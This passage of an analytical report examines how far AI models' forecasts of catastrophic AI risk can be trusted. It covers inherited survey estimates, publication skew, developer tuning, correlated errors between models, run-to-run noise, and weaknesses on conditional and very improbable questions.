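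Copying a market price is sensible when the price is accurate. For global catastrophe, the closest equivalents are published estimates from surveys and prominent individuals. A model that relies on them will reproduce any bias that entry, socialisation and reporting introduced.

### What models inherit from their training

Turning off web search would not solve this, because the training text may also contain the estimates. Kauk's models had no web access, but the question they answered was copied word for word from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. It was the survey's general question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by AI.

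| | 241 AI models | 1,321 machine-learning authors |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

Eighteen percent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, polls, researchers, forecasters or other experts. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. Even a low count would not have shown independence, since a model can reproduce an estimate without mentioning its source.

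The average estimate in published writing can differ greatly from the average among everyone in a field. In the field of 1,000 people from the start of this report, 100 put the risk at 20% and 900 put it at 1%. Suppose each person in the high group publishes 20 articles on the subject and each person in the low group publishes one. The 2,900 articles then have a mean estimate of about 14%, compared with 2.9% for the field. A model trained to imitate the articles would reproduce that skew even if its training data included all of them. A more capable model might learn to correct for some people publishing more than others, but we couldn't tell from a forecast alone whether it had. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether their answers change.

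Companies also train models further to shape how they answer, and their interests could push estimates of AI risk either way, since a low figure reassures customers and a high one can make a company look responsible. Kauk found only modest differences by region. Models from Chinese developers gave odds about 25% higher than those from American developers, which would turn an estimate of 10% into about 12%. Estimates can differ more than that even within one company. In AIRO, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 gave at least three times the probability that Anthropic's Opus 5 did for an AI catastrophe by 2050. But comparing companies would not reveal the effect of tuning if most of them tuned their models in a similar way. Comparing the same model before and after tuning would be more informative.

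### Why agreement between models proves little

The close agreement among Kauk's 241 models may be weak evidence that they are right, because they came from only 33 developers and probably learned from much of the same text. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging *n* models is only as good as averaging *n* / (1 + 0.5(*n* − 1)) independent ones, which is about two for 241 models and 1.6 for AIRO's four. The correlation is invented, but the calculation shows why adding more models may do little. On Metaculus, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points and did much worse than a team of the best ten. Shared errors could explain that, but so could the weak bots in the larger team.

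Forecasts from models released since March 2026 varied less than those from older models, with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points compared with 5.5. The forecasts might be converging on the truth, or the newer models might share more training data.

The organisers' choice of AI models can also affect the forecast. In Kauk's statistical model, the typical estimate rose from 7% for the cheapest AI models to 13.2% for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. AIRO's rule of taking the highest-scoring models may therefore select for higher estimates. As with human experts, those estimates could be higher because more capable models assess the danger more accurately, or for a reason unrelated to accuracy.

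Single answers are also noisy. When Kauk repeated the question, lasting differences between models and reasoning settings accounted for only about 54% of the variation in single answers, and the rest was variation between runs. Averaging five runs raised the first share to 85%. If AIRO's forecasts are similarly noisy, a small change from one week to the next means little.

Kauk used a single English prompt, so the study can't show whether the question's format affects models as strongly as it affects people. A full run costs $35, so it would be cheap to repeat the experiment with answers in the form "1 in X". If the models' estimates then fell sharply, that would suggest the 10% reflects how people usually answer such questions more than a settled estimate of the risk.

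### Conditional and very improbable events

Skill on ordinary questions may not carry over to the conditional questions that make AIRO useful for policy. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander consulted thought models had improved but still trailed top superforecasters. The institute expected a new benchmark within months.

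A correct conditional forecast can also mislead someone choosing a policy. Suppose governments restrict AI only after a frightening accident. Catastrophe could then be more likely in futures with restrictions than in those without, even if the restrictions reduce the danger. The institute is studying whether models can separate cause from correlation. It is using Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same point with one thing changed.

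AI models are also weak at forecasting AI progress. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and that it solved one within months. A model that matches superforecasters can therefore still be inaccurate about AI progress, the subject that matters most for AI risk.

Models at least allow a larger test of very small probabilities. If a model gives 10,000 unrelated events a 0.01% chance each, about one should happen. If about ten happen, its probabilities are roughly ten times too low. A model could answer that many questions, which no panel of people would do, and organisers could draw them from rare events that resolve within weeks. Such a test would show whether a model can distinguish 0.01% from 0.1% when there are past cases to learn from. Extinction has no past cases, and accuracy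 on short-run questions may be a poor guide to who is right on long-run risk, as the XPT's resolved questions showed for people.
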